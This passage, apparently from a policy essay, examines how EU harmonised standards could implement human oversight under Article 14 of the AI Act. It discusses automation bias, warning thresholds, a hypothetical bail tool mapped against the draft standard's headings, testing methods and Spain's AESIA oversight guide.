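According to these titles, the draft connects oversight to risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", overload and conflict, and cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It then sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, people examine results afterwards, as New Jersey's researchers do each year. In alert-triggered intervention, the system alerts someone when a certain condition occurs. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system while it runs.

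The titles mention a person approving each decision before it takes effect only in the part on remote biometric identification. This fits Baum and Laux's reading that Article 14 requires only that a capable person be ready to step in. The text under the other titles could still require prior approval for some systems.

Further clauses cover measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, help with interpreting outputs, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. One title, "Limitations on residual risk", suggests that the draft limits how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer. Such a limit could be important, because without it a provider could respond to every problem just by adding a warning to the court in the manual.

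The page numbers in the list give a rough idea of how much detail each subject gets. The rules on biometric identification fill about two pages. Awareness of automation bias and testing for it together take less than one page, although automation bias affects a much wider range of systems.

The public comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026. No result of the national bodies' vote appears to have been published by early December, and Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists the draft as still under development.

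In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the vote after public comment was favourable, the organisations could skip the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, an objection made in September that the test for automation bias was too weak may not be addressed until the second edition, while providers rely on the first.

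A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is in preparation. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105* describes it as guidance for all types of organisations throughout a system's life, so it addresses the courts and agencies that use a system as well as its provider. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of public comment on the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The standard would create a presumption of conformity only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but it asked for a new European standard on quality management because the existing international one had different aims.

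### How unsure is too unsure?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Michael Veale of University College London asked in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* how unsure a system must be before its screen has to warn the user, and whether 80 percent confidence is low enough for a red warning. If a standards body picks the number, it makes a choice about values that nobody elected it to make. If it leaves the number to providers, in Veale's view it has not really set a standard.

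A technical standard could require a red warning when too few of a tool's flags are right, but engineering knowledge cannot show what the threshold should be. In New Jersey, about 17 percent of released defendants with the violence flag faced a new violent charge. If the standard required a warning whenever fewer than half of a tool's flags were right, New Jersey's flag would carry one, and so would most violence flags in use today. If the threshold were 10 percent, New Jersey's flag would appear without a warning. Judges might well treat defendants differently under the two rules.

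In other fields, legislators make such choices themselves. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of an EU law that sets maximum noise levels for boats in decibels, leaving standards bodies only the technical work of showing how to meet them. The AI Act sets no comparable figure and instead uses words such as "appropriate" and "effective". Galvagna concludes that the Act in effect passes political decisions to private bodies.

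A standard could partly escape Veale's dilemma by requiring the provider to measure how often a flag is right, publish the figure, and leave the cut-off adjustable. This would be a real standard, because a provider that hid the figure or fixed the cut-off would fail it. The political choice of cut-off would fall to a legislature or court, which answers to the public and would have to defend its choice openly. But this works only if that body makes the choice, and a busy court might keep the software's default setting.

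### Why a certificate cannot show that rights are safe

Gornet and Maxwell object more broadly that standards cannot show that a product respects fundamental rights, because whether someone's rights have been violated depends too much on context and requires a court's judgment. The AI Act extends the CE mark to high-risk AI systems. The mark has long indicated that a product meets EU rules on matters such as safety, but legislators had never before used it to show respect for fundamental rights.

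An auditor cannot tell whether a detention is lawful by inspecting the software, because that depends on the facts of the case and how the judge used them. The same certified tool can give the same flag to two defendants, one who threatened a witness whom no release condition would protect, and another for whom a weekly meeting with a supervisor would have been enough. Detaining the first may be lawful, while detaining the second may violate his right to liberty.

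*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces the difficulty to a mismatch between product safety law and fundamental rights law. According to the paper, product safety law is based on the assumption that people can measure harm and compare it with an acceptable level, whereas fundamental rights law requires a judgment about whether a particular interference is proportionate.

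Suppose a provider decides that its hiring software is fair if it selects applicants from every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software fails the test, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Because EU law has relied more on context than on numerical thresholds, the employer's reviewer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair despite this result, or find discrimination in a case where the software passes. A technical standard could require the software to report the 75 percent figure, but it could not determine whether the employer had broken the law.

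This objection is decisive against treating a CE mark as proof that decisions respect people's rights, but not against having a standard. Gornet and Maxwell themselves think standards can encourage good practice, just as a standard for operating theatres can cover the lights and instruments without certifying that every operation was wise.

### What the provider cannot control

The deployer controls much of what makes oversight succeed or fail. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors that researchers associate with automation bias, including tiredness, training, workload, task difficulty, the social environment, and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The provider can influence the screen and the instructions, but it cannot give a caseworker more time or stop her manager from punishing her for overriding the system, as some managers did in Poland.

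Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have a similar duty, because Article 26 requires them to give reviewers the necessary competence, training and support. They also warn that providers may try to meet their own duty by adding a notice. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

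A standard for providers does little to close this gap. A welfare office that buys a system built to the standard must still meet its own duties. The EDPS has separately set out what organisations should supply, including fair working conditions, enough time for review, and training. It also tells them not to use human oversight to assign blame when the system fails. These are mostly decisions about budgets and management, which a provider has no power to make.

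### Who writes the standard and who can read it

If standards contain political choices, it matters who writes the standards. The experts on JTC 21 come from industry, research and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Gornet and Maxwell note that an expert's institution normally pays the cost of membership, and that industry is the largest group in international standardisation. The Commission sends observers to meetings, but they do not draft the text.

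EU law requires the standards bodies to involve organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. The list does not include defendants or benefit claimants, though a trade union or consumer group may speak for them. Galvagna interviewed a small number of experts, most of whom described serious barriers to taking part, including the time it takes, the obscurity of the process and industry's dominance. CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. The Commission says one of its programmes has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, though the programme covers digital technology standards in general.

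Litigation has improved access to the texts. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly because of copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The judgment concerned finished standards with legal effect and did not abolish copyright in standards.

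The public therefore has a much stronger claim to read the oversight standard once the Commission has cited it than while experts are still debating the wording. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, notes that confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing projects. Drafts are opened temporarily for public comment, and BSI, the British standards body, lets people read and comment on them online, but experts have made most of the choices by then.

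The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how the Commission supervises the development of EU standards for AI. The Commission's reply in February 2026 and the documents it supplied clarified several aspects of its role, but in November the Ombudsman still asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

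One remedy would be for public bodies to write the most political parts. Galvagna suggests that the Commission issue "common specifications", detailed rules it adopts itself, for questions that the standards bodies avoid or answer badly. Voters and members of the European Parliament can at least find out what the Commission decided and object, although it is not an elected legislature either.

### What happens without a standard

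Even an imperfect standard may be better than having no concrete, testable criteria. Langer and colleagues warn that without such criteria, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. A provider could build whatever was cheapest and justify it afterwards as the best available option. Honest companies, especially small ones without lawyers, could not tell whether they had done enough.

Much of what reviewers need from software is also ordinary engineering. A standard can require a button that removes an output from the file, a link from each point in a score to the record behind it, and a log of what the system recommended and what the person decided. It can also require a manual that reports how often flags are right and a test of whether people notice wrong outputs. These requirements don't depend on a view about when to jail someone. When the software in Allegheny County read some facts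 as zero, call workers could look up the family's real history, and a standard could require the same access for every reviewer.

Legal certainty becomes a drawback if the standard is weak, because the presumption of conformity protects providers who do only what the standard requires. An inspector would then have to prove that a widely accepted practice was inadequate. A vague clause in a cited standard can therefore do more harm than no clause, particularly on automation bias, where proof is difficult.

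### The bail tool under the draft's headings

Suppose a European court buys a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, and the tool counts as AI under the Act. It flags a 20-year-old man whose earlier charge the prosecutor plans to drop. The middle column of the table shows what a clause under each of the draft's headings could require. These are only possible requirements, because the headings do not state the actual ones.

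| Heading | What a standard could fix | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The provider lists foreseeable failures, including outdated charges | Legislators decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed attack |
| Reaction timeframe | The provider states how soon someone must act to prevent harm | Legislators set the deadline for a hearing |
| Overload and conflict | The provider tests how many files an hour a judge can review reliably | The court assigns enough judges |
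| Retrospective review | The software reports outcomes for different groups of defendants | The court decides who reads the report and who may suspend the tool |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software warns the judge when a charge in the score has changed | Prosecutors keep their records up to date |
| Continuous monitoring | A screen shows a sudden rise in flags | The court gives someone time to watch it |
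| Automation bias testing | The provider tests judges with planted errors | Legislators or regulators set the pass mark |
| Disregard, override, reverse | The judge can set the score aside, replace the recommendation or undo a recorded result | The law says when detention is justified |
| Deployer measures | The provider advises judges to read the file before the score | The court makes sure they do |
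| Instructions for use | The provider states how often the flag is right | Legislators and judges decide whether that is enough to detain someone |

An alert would not help the young man at his first hearing, because the prosecutor's plan is not yet in any database. His lawyer has to mention it. The judge can then use the override function to release him despite the recommendation, and a good standard would prevent the software from hiding that option behind extra screens. But the standard cannot make her confident enough to use it, or protect her from criticism in the newspapers if he attacks someone.

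A technical standard can require software to alert a court when a defendant's risk score changes, but only procedural law can require a judge to hear his case the same afternoon. Suppose a judge detains a defendant whom the software has flagged, and the prosecutor drops the charge two days later. The software can recalculate his score, remove the flag and alert the court, but he stays in jail until a judge orders his release.

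None of the headings covers whether a court should use such a forecast at all. Legislators who share Wang and colleagues' doubts about predictive optimization would have to settle that question in law, because a product standard is written on the assumption that the product will be sold.

### Checklists and tests

A standard also has to specify how a provider can show that it has complied. One of the two approaches Langer and colleagues describe is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that a stop button exists and that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias. The EDPS published a checklist on human intervention in May 2026. Checklists are cheap, and auditors can use them to catch providers who have done nothing. But a reviewer who has had the training and knows where the stop button is can still approve every wrong output.

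It is also hard to know where such a list should end. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add items about reviewers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, each in more or less detail. How often an auditor should repeat the check is also unclear.

The other approach is to test whether reviewers catch errors. This comes much closer to what Article 14 requires, but it needs specialists and money, and the results may not carry over from one court to another. Someone would also have to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

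Small tests can also mislead. Suppose judges catch 12 of 20 planted errors. Their detection rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent, so the provider could not tell whether they miss about a fifth of errors or nearly two-thirds. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent. A large provider could reach 200 by pooling results from many courts, though this would hide differences between the courts.

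Setting a pass mark raises Veale's dilemma again. If the standard requires reviewers to catch 80 percent of planted errors, its drafters have decided that missing 20 percent is acceptable. If it requires only that the provider run a test, a provider whose reviewers catch 10 percent could comply. A sensible compromise would again be for the provider to publish the results, including both the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly rejected. Buyers could then compare products, and a regulator could set a minimum for the riskiest uses.

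Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with testing, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. For decisions about liberty, it would be safer to require a test unless the provider can show that an existing test covers the same tool, task and working conditions.

### Proving automation bias in court

Testing before sale matters more because automation bias is hard to prove afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision almost never shows it. If a judge follows a wrong flag, she may have relied on it too much, or she may have read the file carefully and reached the same mistaken view. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions, usually in experiments, and recreating a court's working conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

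A court would also need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. A benefits calculation may have a right answer, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bail decision has no measure of correctness outside the legal procedure, so the only way to judge the outcome is through another procedure, such as an appeal.

They conclude that expert evidence about working conditions is the most practical option for now. An expert could examine what reviewers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. If a judge had confirmed forty flags at ten seconds each, the problem would be clear without an experiment. However, the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and the average pretrial period in New Jersey was 337 days. A European court with similar delays could delete the time stamps before the trial, unless another law required it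 to keep them longer.

The presumption of conformity makes it even harder for an inspector to challenge a provider, because the provider can point to the standard while the inspector has to prove a psychological effect that rarely shows in any single case. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with new findings. They would also include other biases, such as people's tendency to distrust algorithms, because a provider that worries only about over-reliance may push reviewers into rejecting good outputs. Referring to current research would keep the standard from being limited to what was known in 2026, but it would also reduce the certainty that companies want from a standard, since experts disagree about the research.

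The affected person can also turn to the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. If a lender's clerk follows a score in almost every case, the lender could not defend itself just by showing that the clerk's screen had a certified override button.

### Spain's official guide

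Spain's AI supervisory agency has tried to turn Article 14 into practical advice with a guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), which grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is free and not binding, and the agency describes it as a help until harmonised standards arrive.

The guide goes further than the headings of the European draft on one point. It usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high, because mistakes may be difficult to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes payments to families in need, an official considers each family's circumstances and confirms or changes the amount. The software records both its proposal and the official's decision. But the guide lets the deployer choose how much autonomy to give the system, so an agency that wanted to save money could disregard the recommendation.

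The guide also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the software produces wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. It must work only in a test environment, so that no family receives a wrong amount. This is a concrete way to address automation bias, and a standard could easily require it. It suits payments better than forecasts, because an official can recognise an amount that does not match a family's income. For a bail tool, the provider could plant an error in the inputs, such as a charge that no longer exists, but it could not plant a forecast that everyone knew to be wrong.

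The rest of the guide shows how easily such advice turns into paperwork. It lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers, including eight manuals on how the user interface supports other articles of the Act. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a file and no pass mark for the forced-error test, so a welfare office could produce every document and still give its officials ninety seconds to review each family's file.

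The European standard could better connect the provider's tests to the deployer's duties by requiring the instructions for use to state the conditions under which reviewers passed the test, such as a limit of six files an hour and a score hidden until they had made a provisional decision. Deployers must follow those instructions, although a welfare office might argue that Article 26 leaves caseloads to its own judgement. But if the office gave officials forty files an hour, it would have to explain to a regulator or a court why it expected them to catch errors when nobody had shown that they could at that pace.
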